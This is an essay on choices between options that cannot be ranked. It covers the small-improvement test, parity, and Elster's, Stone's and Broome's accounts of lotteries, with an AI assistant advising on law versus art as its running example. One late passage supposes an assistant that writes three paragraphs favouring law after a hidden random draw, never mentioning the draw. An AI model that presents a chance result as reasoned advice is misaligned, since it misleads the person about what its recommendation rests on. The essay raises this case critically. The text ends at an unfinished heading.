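# Lotteries and Randomization as Responses to Options That Cannot Be Ranked

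## Options that cannot be ranked, and what a lottery does

A person can carefully compare two good options, such as two careers or two cities, and still find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Drawing lots is one way to settle such a choice. Societies have also long used lots to distribute burdens and goods, and Elster's (1987) lectures, *Taming Chance*, list jury service, military drafts, land and kidney machines as examples. Philosophers disagree about whether a lottery is a principled response to options that nobody can rank. This disagreement now matters in practice because people bring such choices to AI systems, and the designers have to decide how the systems should respond.

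Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether to train as a lawyer or as an artist. Law would bring security and the work of argument, while art would bring independence and the pleasure of making things. The person has the talent for both and has thought about the choice for months, and neither career is better for them overall. The assistant could pick one anyway, describe both without recommending either, or toss a coin. The case closely resembles one that the philosopher Joseph Raz described in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where the choice was between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

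### The small-improvement test

The small-improvement test is the standard argument against concluding that two careers are equally good just because neither is better. Call the legal career A and the artistic career B, and let A+ be the same legal career with a somewhat higher salary.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B for this person.
2. A+ is better than A, since the person would welcome the money.
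3. A+ is not better than B. Someone torn between law and art does not usually stop being torn because the law firm pays a little more.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, and so A+ would be better than B. By step 3 it is not. A and B are therefore not equally good.

Two sacks of equal weight behave differently. Add a handful of grain to one of them and the scale tips.

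Ruth Chang, the philosopher who gave the argument its usual name, points out in *Hard Choices* that a comparison always holds in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. In the example, it is goodness as a career for this person, and it has to stay the same throughout the argument. If money had no bearing on how good a career is for this person, step 2 would be false, and the argument would work only by switching to a different consideration partway through. The improvement must also be large enough for the person to be sure of it. If a one per cent raise falls within the margin of error of the person's judgment, the example should use a five per cent raise instead.

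The idea predates its name. Leonard Savage used a related test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, and Ronald de Sousa argued in 1974 that a person may prefer neither of two options without being indifferent between them. Raz moved the argument from preferences to the value of the options themselves. For him, the mark of such a pair is that neither option is better and that there "is (or could be) another option which is better than one" but not better than the other (quoted from Raz's book by Andersson and Herlitz, 2022, in *Value Incommensurability*). Steps 1 and 3 are judgments about cases, so the argument is only as strong as those judgments. But Chang cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do make them.

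### Five explanations of a tie that is not a tie

Philosophers have offered several accounts of cases in which neither option seems better, and the drawbacks of flipping a coin differ under each.

Equality is the simplest case. Two tins of the same soup are equally good, and so are two different options whose advantages cancel out exactly. Choosing between them by coin flip loses nothing. But any improvement to one of two equal options makes it better than the other, which is not true of law and art.

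On the ignorance account, one career really is better (or the two really are equal), but the person cannot tell, as with two drugs that no trial has yet compared. A coin flip might then discard a better option that more inquiry would have found, although Elster notes that finding out can take more effort than the difference is worth. Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so missing information cannot be the explanation. The same may hold for a graver choice, between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. The dessert case shows that ignorance need not be the whole explanation, but the reply is less persuasive for careers, because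 nobody gets to try both before deciding, and Chang grants that people who face hard choices are usually also ignorant of a lot.

A third group, whose best-known member is John Broome, appeals to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, in which case it would be neither true nor false that law is the better career for this person. The group adds that the small-improvement test cannot rule this out, because its steps may themselves be borderline. They also argue that their view is simpler, since everyone already accepts that language is vague and no new relations between values are needed. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability at all. His argument depends on a principle to which critics have produced many counterexamples, according to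 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

Two options are incomparable when no overall comparison holds between them: neither is better and they are not equally good, and there is nothing positive to add about how they stand to each other. Raz read the lawyer and the clarinettist this way. He gave a more striking example too, the offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Someone who takes offence at the offer need not believe that a month of companionship is worth more than the sum. The offence comes from the suggestion that the two are open to comparison at all. (Philosophers set aside pairs such as the number four and the colour blue, which nobody can compare for tastiness because neither has a taste.)

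Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this relation parity. The stock example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different for "equally creative" to be right. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that a small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is also comparable with every other sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

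This pattern resembles the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap, so readers may distrust it. Chang sees the resemblance and argues in the last stage of the paper that these are not borderline cases. Several critics remain unconvinced. *Hard Choices* describes options on a par as lying in the same neighbourhood of value but differing greatly in kind, so that there is a real difference between them which favours neither. For Chang, this means that a coin flip suits equal options but not options on a par.

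No account has won general agreement, so the terms used here should not presuppose one. Options are unranked when none is better than the others and they are not equal, whatever the explanation. On the ignorance account, options only appear to be unranked. A hard choice is one between unranked options, each of which is better in some respects.

### No common unit is not the same as no comparison

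The word "incommensurable" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature. It comes from Greek geometry, where the followers of Pythagoras discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Yet the diagonal is obviously longer. Values can also lack a common unit and still be ranked. There may be no unit for measuring what a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's life, but Chang observes that the achievement is still clearly better.

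In the strict sense, options are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement, and incomparable if they cannot be compared overall. A missing unit does not by itself make a choice hard, so the lack of a common scale for security and artistic freedom is a poor argument for tossing a coin. The assistant would first need grounds to think that the careers as wholes are unranked. Many authors use the two terms differently. Raz treated them as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options "incommensurable" whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, and Andersson and Herlitz use the word for every unconventional relation, including parity and vagueness.

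### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

A person can still act after running out of reasons to prefer one option. In their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use "choosing" only for cases where differences in a person's preferences determine what the person takes, and "picking" for cases where the preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of being offered one candy from a bowl of candies that look identical. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says that people pick everywhere, from the grocery store to the voting booth, and that picking has the advantage of being easier than choosing.

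It is less clear that a person can pick a career as they would pick a candy from a bowl. Picking in the 1977 sense requires indifference, and the small-improvement test shows that the person torn between law and art is not indifferent. If picking means only selecting an option without a reason to prefer it to the others, a person can also pick between unranked careers. Chang objects to this wider use, keeping "picking" for equal options and calling arbitrary selection between incomparable ones "plumping", which in her view is not an exercise of rational agency at all. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) puts the largest decisions in a separate category. These choices transform a person's beliefs and values, cannot be taken back, and leave the rejected option with what she calls a "shadow presence" in the person's later life. Her tentative examples include someone gifted enough to become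 either a concert pianist or a mathematician. A method that is harmless for choosing between candies may therefore need further defence when the options are careers.

A lottery selects an option by a chance device with stated probabilities, which are equal unless someone sets them otherwise. Elster takes from Thomas Gataker, who published a treatise on lots in 1619, the point that in a lottery somebody deliberately lets a mechanism without intentions decide. When a person picks without such a device, nobody knows the probabilities, and habit or an unnoticed bias may guide the pick. Medical researchers randomize for this reason, since a doctor who assigned patients personally might unintentionally give the new treatment to the healthier ones. A lottery still requires some picking. Somebody has to decide that heads means law and tails means art, and if a second coin settles that, somebody has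 to decide what its sides mean.

Unlike a lottery, a fixed arbitrary rule gives a result that is known in advance and never varies. If the assistant always follows alphabetical order, "artist" precedes "lawyer" for everyone who asks, so art always gets any advantage of coming first, even though no one has judged it the better option. Such rules can also correlate with traits that the people who wrote them never considered. Atlantic City officials once selected jurors partly by the fifth letter of their surnames. Elster reports that some panels then contained large numbers of Jewish names, such as Wiseman and Feldman, and others large numbers of Italian ones. In *State v. Long*, a court held that the city's selection practices violated the defendant's right to a jury drawn from a representative cross section of the community.

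It is also not enough for the result to be hard to predict. Gataker imagined two travellers who disagree about the road and agree to follow the next bird that flies past. As far as they know, the bird is equally likely to fly either way, and Elster thinks that may be enough for them to consider the procedure fair, provided neither can foresee or influence the bird's flight. That condition is hard to guarantee. According to Herodotus, Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius won by arranging for his horse to meet a mare there beforehand. An AI assistant that recommends law on Monday and art on Tuesday is unpredictable to its users, but if nobody has set or measured the probabilities, it could be recommending law nine times in ten. Physical devices can fail too. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used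 serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, the first 2,400 draws produced no number between 300 and 600, probably because nobody had mixed the capsules properly.

Equal probability is the obvious standard for a fair draw, but its meaning is disputed. Stone (2010), in *Lotteries and Probability Theory*, considers four conceptions of probability (frequentist, objective, subjective and logical) and concludes that only the logical one makes sense of what lotteries contribute to decisions. On that conception, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a proposition, so a coin is fair if the available evidence supports heads and tails equally. Some lotteries are deliberately unequal. Georgia's 1832 land lottery gave one chance to ordinary citizens and two to orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families. Weighting a lottery in this way reflects a view about who should have priority,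 even though chance still determines the winners.

### What an adviser could randomize

An assistant could use chance at three points in its answer. One is when it chooses which option to name. With *n* options in the draw, each has a probability of 1/*n*, and the person hears about only one of them. If a coin flip between art and law lands on art, the assistant answers "art" and doesn't mention law unless it explains the draw.

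It could instead present every option and choose only their order at random. If all 120 possible orders of five careers are equally likely, each career has a one in five chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. The person sees every option and still makes the decision. But readers do not give every line of a list equal attention, so the order still affects exposure, the share of readers' attention that an item receives because of its place.

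When there are too many options to present, the assistant could draw a short list at random. If it draws three careers from twelve, each has a one in four chance of appearing. An assistant can also combine these methods, for instance by drawing a short list at random and then ordering it alphabetically.

All three raise two questions. The first is whether randomizing is justified, that is, whether a person or an adviser who has no reason to prefer one option has good reason to let chance select, or at least does nothing wrong by it. The second is whether randomizing avoids ranking. A fair coin treats law and art alike *ex ante*, before the draw, but *ex post*, after it, one career has the assistant's recommendation or the top line and the other does not. Somebody must also have decided which options go into the draw, and an assistant that tosses a coin between law and art has already placed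 dentistry below both. The answers to the two questions can differ. A coin flip might be a reasonable way to give a deadlocked person some answer even though it puts one career ahead of the other, and an even-handed draw might still be a bad way to choose someone's career.

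## Elster and Stone on drawing lots when reasons run out

### Neurath's lost travellers

In January 1913 the economist and philosopher Otto Neurath lectured to the Philosophical Society of the University of Vienna on the psychology of decisions. He began with advice from the third part of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*. Travellers lost in a forest should walk in a straight line, even one chosen only by chance, rather than stand still or keep changing direction, because the line will at least bring them out of the trees somewhere. Descartes meant this for everyday life, where people often lack the time or information to apply his rational method. According to Poettinger (2017), in *The Uses of Rationality*, Neurath thought that people are always lost in the forest, and that reasoning, like magic and religion before it, is one of the ways they have found to limit the pain of deciding.

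Neurath used "auxiliary motive" for whatever settles a question when the reasons leave several options open. Stoeltzner (2001), in *Otto Neurath 1913–1915*, describes auxiliary motives as procedures that add no new content to the question. Tossing a coin or throwing dice is the purest kind, but a vote, an instinct or an analogy can also serve. Neurath wanted scientists to use them too, when the evidence supported two theories equally. He called it pseudorationalism to claim insight where none is available, and Stoeltzner adds in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* that Neurath also thought it wasted resources.

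The forest example is persuasive because standing still is the worst option and every direction looks the same. It shows that the travellers should pick a direction and keep to it, but not that they need a coin, since they could just as well follow whoever happens to be in front. The travellers also don't know the way, which a map would solve. More information wouldn't tell someone torn between law and art which career is better, unless the ignorance account of hard choices is right.

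### Elster's four conditions

Elster, a political scientist and philosopher, developed the idea at length in his 1987 lectures. He associates lotteries with four overlapping concepts: uncertainty, indifference, indeterminacy and incommensurability. By the last part of the lectures, he uses indeterminacy as the general term for situations in which reasons fail to single out an option, and treats the other three as ways such situations arise.

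Indifference covers exact ties, as when two candidates win the same number of votes or two applicants to a medical school have the same number of points. Under uncertainty, the options are equally good as far as anyone knows, and further inquiry is not worth its cost. Elster remarks in a footnote that cases of indifference strictly belong here too, because anyone could break a tie by learning more about the options. (By the small-improvement test, this need not work for unranked options.)

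Incommensurability comes closest to the choice between law and art. Elster uses the word for options that nobody can reliably compare, however hard they try, which this report calls incomparable options. A hospital with one kidney to allocate might try to compare the social usefulness of a tax lawyer and a public defender, or the past contributions of a general and a factory worker. Individuals face the same difficulty when they cannot make trade-offs between the several dimensions on which their options differ. Elster also includes cases in which a person can value the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Career choices often involve both difficulties.

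Elster concludes from these conditions that where there is no reason to choose one option over another, we "might as well" select at random. He thinks reason sometimes requires randomizing in what he calls strategic decisions, where each party has to anticipate what the others will do, knowing that they are doing the same. A poker player who always bluffs in the same pattern will lose money. The Naskapi, a people of the Labrador peninsula, chose the direction of a hunt by reading the cracks in a burnt caribou shoulder blade, and one anthropologist conjectured that this kept the animals from learning the hunters' habits. Elster calls a decision parametric when the person can take the surroundings, including other people's behaviour, as given. In parametric decisions a lottery is sometimes allowed but rarely if ever rationally required. The person choosing between law and art may toss a coin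 but doesn't have to, because nobody is trying to outguess them.

Elster adds the qualification that a habit of tossing a coin on every permissible occasion could be rational, even though no single toss is required, because it would save a lot of deliberation. A habit of simply picking an option on those occasions would presumably save as much.

For institutions he reaches a stronger conclusion. When nothing relevant separates the candidates for a scarce good, he thinks reason prescribes a lottery. A hospital could instead give the last kidney to the tallest patient, or to the ugliest, but such rules create problems. If a rule depends on something people can change, they will change it in ways that harm themselves or society, as men did when they mutilated themselves to escape conscription. If it depends on something they cannot change, it may correlate with advantages they already have,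 since tall and beautiful people tend to earn more. A lottery avoids both problems and is simple enough to use almost anywhere. Most of these reasons don't apply when a person is choosing between two careers, because no rival applicants are trying to influence the result.

### The custody example

Elster applies the argument to custody disputes between divorcing parents, following a suggestion by his colleague Karl O. Moene. Courts in most Western countries must decide these cases in the best interests of the child, which they usually take to mean finding the fitter parent. Evidence of neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder can show that one parent is clearly unfit. But in most cases, Elster argues, nobody can establish the probabilities and value judgments needed to show that the child would be better off with one parent than the other. He takes this indeterminacy by itself as an argument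 for a lottery.

Elster puts more weight on a second argument, which holds even if a court can tell which parent is better. Finding out takes time, and a contested case usually makes the parents more hostile to each other, with devastating effects on the child. Only harm to the child counts here, because the parents' expenses and the court's time would not justify giving the child a worse home.

Elster states this in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Let *d* be how much better off the child would be with the better parent, *p* the probability that a court would identify that parent, and *c* the harm that the litigation would do to the child. Measured from life with the worse parent, litigation has an expected value of *pd* − *c* for the child, and a coin toss has an expected value of ½*d*. The coin toss is therefore better whenever

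*c* > (*p* − ½)*d*.

If the court would be right seven times in ten, a coin toss is better whenever the harm of litigation exceeds a fifth of *d*, the difference between the parents. When the parents are nearly equal, *d* is small, so even a little harm is enough. If the parents are incomparable, *d* is undefined, and only the first argument supports the coin toss.

The formula would also favour any other quick procedure. A rule that always awarded custody to the older parent would spare the child the litigation just as well as a coin toss, and it would be right equally often if age has nothing to do with fitness. The harm done by prolonging the decision is therefore a reason to stop deliberating, but preferring a coin to a rule requires another reason, such as fairness to the parents. A lottery might even encourage some disputes, because a parent with a weak case would have an even chance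 of winning by refusing to settle.

The proposal has had little support. Elster quotes a law review article that called it "callous", and in an interview with Guénard and Landemore (2008), *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, he conceded that it seemed absurd to most people. But he also told them about a man who phoned in while Elster was explaining the idea on a Chicago radio programme. The man and his wife had applied to adopt a child and lost in a draw, and they were much happier about this than they would have been if someone had judged their parenting skills inadequate.

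Elster's lectures give a reason not to rely on this story. If a cheap and reliable way of screening people exists, nobody will accept a deliberately worse one to protect the losers' feelings. Elster imagines a class in which one A paper in ten receives a B at random, so that everyone with a B can suppose they deserved better. Some students would insist on correct grades. The comfort a lottery gives is a welcome side effect when there are other reasons to hold one. The couple also had no child to lose, and Elster agreed in the interview that losing custody of one's own child would hurt much more.

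### Why people avoid lotteries

If lotteries are so often permissible, it is odd that people seldom use them. Elster explains, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." People keep weighing and arguing after this can no longer change the answer, because they want reasons for what they do. Courts are an example. An English decision of 1665 allowed jurors who could not agree to cast lots as an alternative to a retrial. The rule lasted eleven years, and by the eighteenth century casting lots had become a serious misdemeanour for a jury. More recently, a commission in Louisiana recommended disciplinary action against a Baton Rouge judge who gave the appearance of deciding cases by tossing coins. Elster says the law presupposes that judges must, and therefore can, reach a clear decision.

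He also draws on psychology. After a close decision, people tend to rearrange the arguments so that the option they took looks clearly better. The psychologist Roger Shepard suggested that people can also do this beforehand, unconsciously looking for a way of seeing the choice that gives one option, no matter which, a clear advantage, and then deciding on that basis. Someone torn between law and art might spend a week thinking mostly about rent, become a lawyer, and remember it as a reasoned choice.

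Elster reports one experiment, which Amos Tversky had told him about before it was published. Participants read descriptions of two apartments that differed in price and in distance from campus. They could take one, or keep looking and risk losing both. Some were offered two quite good apartments, each better than the other in one respect. Others were offered two fairly poor ones, one of which was better in both respects. More people kept looking in the first group, even though their apartments were better. Elster infers that they wanted a clear-cut decision more than a good apartment. He gives no figures, and people in the first group may have been hoping for a third apartment that combined the advantages of the first two. But those with two poor apartments had at least as much reason to hope for something better, so the result does fit his diagnosis. *Rituals of Reason* (2022), a Lancaster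 University working paper that borrows Elster's phrase, studies whether people also avoid lotteries themselves by looking at the choices they make about random procedures.

In the last pages of the lectures, Elster says the basic reason for using lotteries is honesty. Some decisions will be arbitrary whatever we do, and a person who tosses a coin admits it. Elster quotes a 1766 letter in which Samuel Johnson told James Boswell that people who deliberate at length about how to spend their lives must in the end "conclude by chance". Johnson thought human beings lack the faculties to prefer one future way of life to another on good grounds.

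This is close to the choice between law and art, but honesty requires only admitting that one has no reason to prefer either option. Someone who says "I have no reason to prefer law, and I am going to be a lawyer" is as honest as someone who tosses a coin. Tossing a coin also gives some protection against later self-deception, because it is hard to misremember a coin toss as a good argument for law.

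### Stone's lottery principle

Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, builds a general theory on this kind of protection. In his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), he argues that lotteries have a "sanitizing effect" because they prevent bad reasons from influencing the result. They also exclude good reasons. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a lottery is therefore a proper way to decide when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. This is clearest when no good reasons remain. A lottery can also be proper when good reasons remain but nobody can let them in without letting in the bad ones as well.

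Florence is an example of how the test applies when good reasons remain. The city drew lots for political office, and Elster thinks this made sense because officials would otherwise have used their posts to enrich themselves or strengthen their faction. The humanist Leonardo Bruni complained that the practice removed any motive for prudent conduct, since nobody tries to deserve a post that chance will fill. Both effects could be real. Under Stone's principle, judging the Florentine system requires comparing the harm done by faction with the harm done by the loss of merit, but the principle doesn't determine which was greater.

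In an online discussion of the blog post *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?*, Stone addressed the apparent contradiction in having a reason to ignore reasons. He distinguished first-order reasons, which count for or against the options, from second-order reasons, which count for or against a way of deciding between them. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the names has a good second-order reason to exclude certain information, and a lottery extends that exclusion to all information.

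The principle has been criticized as a theory of every use of lots. Stone applies it even to random samples of citizens meant to mirror the population. A review of *The Luck of the Draw* on the blog Equality by Lot objects that these samples have the benefit of representing the population well, which has nothing to do with keeping reasons out. The objection is fair for citizens' assemblies, but it has little bearing on a choice between two options, where there is no population to represent.

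A lottery is only one way to proceed when reasons do not determine an answer. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes picking, randomizing, deferring and judging, and holds that each may be appropriate in different circumstances. Judging, in his sense, means choosing an option in the belief that good reasons favour it, even though those reasons are difficult or impossible to state. In the online discussion he mentions Sartre's example of someone who must either join the Resistance or stay at home with an ailing mother. One commenter replied that such decisions are best made "by flipping a coin or consulting a soothsayer". But if the person's judgment reflects good reasons they cannot state, a coin toss ignores those reasons. The blog post itself supports excluding intuition, on the ground that quick intuitive judgments are mostly unreliable when people select others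 for jobs or public office. This is less convincing when someone has thought for months about their own life and feels drawn to art without being able to explain why. That feeling could be a prejudice or the best evidence the person has, and a coin toss excludes it in both cases.

### When nobody is biased

A shopper choosing among identical cans of soup, with no stake in which one they take, is in no danger of choosing for bad reasons. The decision doesn't need sanitizing, so Stone's principle provides no argument for tossing a coin rather than taking the nearest can, and tossing a coin takes longer. Elster's view of parametric decisions leads to the same result.

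A defender of lotteries can reply that people rarely know that they are unbiased. Stone points out that a lottery excludes the reasons people don't acknowledge as well as those they do, so it offers some protection against hidden bias. This protection matters more when someone decides on behalf of others, who cannot check the decider's reasons. Elster imagines allocating ten places among twenty pupils by matching the class list with a patternless sequence of ten zeros and ten ones. The pupils may suspect favouritism if someone chose the sequence by hand, since many other sequences would have looked just as irregular. They would accept even a regular alternation of zeros and ones if they were satisfied that an unbiased machine had produced it.

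The reply is also stronger when the choice is repeated. A habit that makes one person slightly more likely to pick law over art hardly worsens a single choice. But an adviser who picks for 100,000 people and, without noticing, says "law" 55 per cent of the time will recommend law to about 5,000 more of them than a fair coin would.

None of this gives someone making a single decision much reason to prefer a coin toss. The philosopher Tim Henning went further in 2015 and argued that lotteries have no moral advantage over arbitrary choice even in grave cases, such as deciding which of two people to save. Shkurko (2024), in *Social Randomization*, replies that Henning looks at such choices in isolation and leaves out the practical benefits of lotteries, which can matter morally. For example, if a lottery saves the cost of a long selection process, the money can go to people who need it. This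 is a good reason to prefer a lottery to careful evaluation, but it does not answer Henning's argument, because arbitrary choice saves the same money.

### How reasons can get back in

One reader in the online discussion objected to the idea of doing away with reasons, since someone still has to choose the possible results and their probabilities. The strength of this objection depends on whether it is applied to how options are matched to outcomes, what the odds are, or which options are in the pool.

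Elster accepts that the matching comes down to picking in the end, but with a fair coin it makes no difference how people pick. Let *h* be the probability of heads and *q* the probability that a person assigns law to heads, and suppose that they settle this before the toss and cannot foresee the result. The probability that law wins is then

*qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*).

When *h* is ½, this equals ½ for any *q*, so someone who always assigns their favourite to heads gains nothing. But when *h* is 0.6, always doing so gives the favourite a 60 per cent chance. Choosing the assignment is therefore harmless as long as the device is fair and its result is unknown.

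Gataker observed that people sometimes settle a question by a past event whose outcome they do not yet know. He argued that because not even God can change the past, the result of a lottery cannot in general reveal God's particular will. Elster replies that God could instead influence how people match the outcomes with the options. A person who secretly knew the result could do the same, so Elster suggests that one person propose the event and another do the matching.

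Reasons can still openly affect a lottery's odds. West German medical schools gave each applicant a chance of admission proportional to the applicant's points. The points reflected reasons, good or bad, and those reasons still affected each applicant's chances in the draw. Broome defends such weighting as fair when people have unequal claims to a good. Even if such weighting is fair, a lottery with unequal odds sanitizes the decision less than one with equal odds.

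Equal odds do not fully solve the problem either, because they depend on how the options are divided. An even draw between law and art gives each one chance in two. If someone lists criminal law and company law separately, an even draw among the three options gives law two chances in three. A person who wants law to win can therefore raise its odds through the list, without tampering with the draw. Elster sees a similar weakness in the idea that all outcomes are equally probable when nothing is known about them, because logic alone does not determine what counts as one outcome.

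Stone has a partial answer to this. Reasons are supposed to shape the pool, and a hospital should leave out patients who do not need a kidney. His principle concerns how the result is drawn from the pool. That is a sound defence of lotteries in general, but it means that a lottery does not protect against an adviser who leaves an option out for a bad reason.

### Randomizing by default

Shkurko thinks the arguments so far put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Organizations rarely consider a lottery for anything important, so its advantages never come up. Under his "Default Randomization Principle," people should treat randomization as the default wherever they could use it in principle, and then look for reasons against it. They should reject the default whenever they have important reasons to, and a draw may be only one part of a procedure, as when a funder first removes the weak applications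 and then draws among the rest. He presents the principle as a heuristic for social and political problems, and lists lower costs and less corruption among its possible benefits.

He answers the complaint that lotteries devalue reason by saying that choosing a procedure is itself an exercise of reason. If the people who evaluate job applicants are lazy and prejudiced and think they are underpaid, an organization could sensibly prefer a mechanical method. This is in effect Stone's test, since the bad reasons that the method excludes outweigh the good ones. His example of a nuclear attack is less convincing. He suggests that an official with a few minutes to respond might reasonably choose at random among prepared responses, because this would relieve a paralysing psychological pressure. But the responses could differ enormously in how many people they would kill, so a random choice would exclude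 very strong reasons for preferring one to another.

The default would work best where the same kind of decision recurs and officials have something to gain from favouritism. It helps less with a single hard choice. A person has to know that two careers are unranked before concluding that there is no important reason against the coin, and finding that out takes all the deliberation that the default might have saved. If the person tosses the coin too soon, they may end up with the worse career. Shkurko acknowledges that lotteries are rare outside trivial cases, so there is little evidence about their benefits and drawbacks.

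### An adviser with leanings

When the person torn between law and art asks an AI assistant simply to name one, Stone's test fairly clearly favours an equal draw over the assistant's own pick. Bad reasons could influence that pick, since training may have left the assistant with a leaning towards secure, well-paid work, or the company that runs it may earn money from law schools that advertise. The good reasons would be facts about the person, who has already weighed them without finding either career better. A draw therefore blocks the bad reasons and loses little. It has to come from a random number generator, or the bad reasons can still affect the result.

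The answer changes if the assistant could instead describe both careers and let the person choose. The assistant's leanings could then affect only the descriptions, and the person could act on reasons they cannot put into words. Replacing the person's choice with a binding draw would therefore block fewer bad reasons and more good ones than replacing the assistant's choice would.

The protection also ends once the outcome is known. The Equality by Lot review quotes Stone as accepting that a lottery can sanitize only the stages of a decision before that point. Suppose the generator selects law and the assistant then writes three paragraphs on the advantages of a legal career without mentioning the draw. The person will read them as advice, although the assistant would have written in favour of art if the draw had gone the other way.

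## Broome on fairness between people, and whether it extends to options

### Claims and other reasons

While Elster and Stone start with a decider who has run out of good reasons or cannot keep out bad ones, the philosopher John Broome starts with the people who want the good. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires choosing randomly among candidates for a good that cannot go to all of them, and argues that a utilitarian approach cannot answer the question. If two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them has the same expected value as either one, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss the coin. Yet many people think that tossing it is fairer than simply giving the good to someone. Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness" sets out a theory that explains why.

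In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when a reason to give it to them is also a duty owed to them. Need, merit, a right or a debt of gratitude can each give rise to a claim, but need is not always enough. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour they have helped before may owe them one, but hardly anyone else does. Other reasons to benefit a person are not duties to that person. If a sick surgeon would go on to save other patients, that is a reason to treat the surgeon first, but not a duty owed to the surgeon.

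Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Broome counts only the second requirement as one of fairness, so fairness depends entirely on how people fare compared with one another. If several people have equal claims and all get nothing, they have been treated perfectly fairly, though perhaps terribly in other ways.

### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. They have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant respect, so their claims are equal. The hospital could throw the kidney away, which would be perfectly fair but leave both patients without a transplant. It could simply give the kidney to the first patient, which would satisfy one claim and override another that is just as strong. Or it could toss a coin. Only one patient would get the kidney, so the result would still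 be unfair to some extent, but each would have had an equal chance of getting it, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of their claims.

A coin toss is therefore second best in fairness. The hospital should toss the coin anyway, because the good that the kidney will do outweighs the remaining unfairness. In other cases, the unfairness can outweigh the good. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw, a preference that has some justification on Broome's theory.

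Now let the claims differ. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, imagine that the strength of a patient's claim depends on the probability of survival, which is 0.51 for one patient and 0.49 for the other. Broome proposes a weighted lottery for such cases, with each person's chance in proportion to their claim. If the claims have strengths *c*₁ and *c*₂, the first patient's chance is

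*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂),

which here comes to 51 per cent. Broome's reason is that the second patient would have had an even chance if the claims had been equal, and it is implausible that a claim only slightly weaker should earn no chance at all.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that this only reports what Broome finds plausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Piller finds a further argument in the 1984 paper. If lotteries were fair only between exactly equal claims, the slightest difference in strength would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is too important for that. Piller admits that this will not persuade anyone who sees no fairness in a lottery between unequal claims. Like the small-improvement test, the case for weighted lotteries rests largely on judgments about examples.

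The philosopher Brad Hooker offers an example that points the other way. One person needs a medicine to stay alive, and another needs it to save a little finger. Even if a lottery gave the first person a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine, it seems wrong to take any risk that it will go to the second.

Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery here. A weighted lottery is fair as a procedure, but it may produce an unfair result, and the decider has to compare the two. In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the chances that match the two claims, with *a* greater than *b* and the two adding up to 1. Giving the good straight to the stronger claimant costs the weaker one a chance of *b*. A lottery avoids that loss, but with probability *b* the weaker claimant wins. Suppose that such a result is unfair to the degree *k*(*a* − *b*), where *k* is the importance of an unfair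 result relative to a lost chance. The lottery is then fairer when *bk*(*a* − *b*) is less than *b*, which simplifies to

*k*(*a* − *b*) < 1.

If *k* is 2, the left side is 0.04 at odds of 51 to 49, so a lottery is fairer. At 90 to 10 the left side is 1.6, and a lottery is no longer fairer. If *k* is 1 or less, a lottery is always fairer, and Hooker's objection stands. Broome's theory does not fix the value of *k*. Piller treats the comparison as a further ethical judgment, and points out that Broome recommends lotteries only when claims are equal or roughly equal.

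### Saving five people or one

A rescuer can save either five people or one person, and all six have equally strong claims. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that the only fair way to decide is to toss a coin, which gives each of the six a one-in-two chance of being saved. A lottery that gave the group of five a five-in-six chance would leave the other person with one in six, despite an equally strong claim.

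Broome nevertheless thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing a coin. A coin toss would save three people on average, and the greater good of saving all five outweighs the fairness of the toss. So a lottery may be wrong even if it is the fair way to decide. The rescuer also has a decisive reason to save the five, so this is not a case where reasons leave the choice open.

### Whether a chance counts for anything

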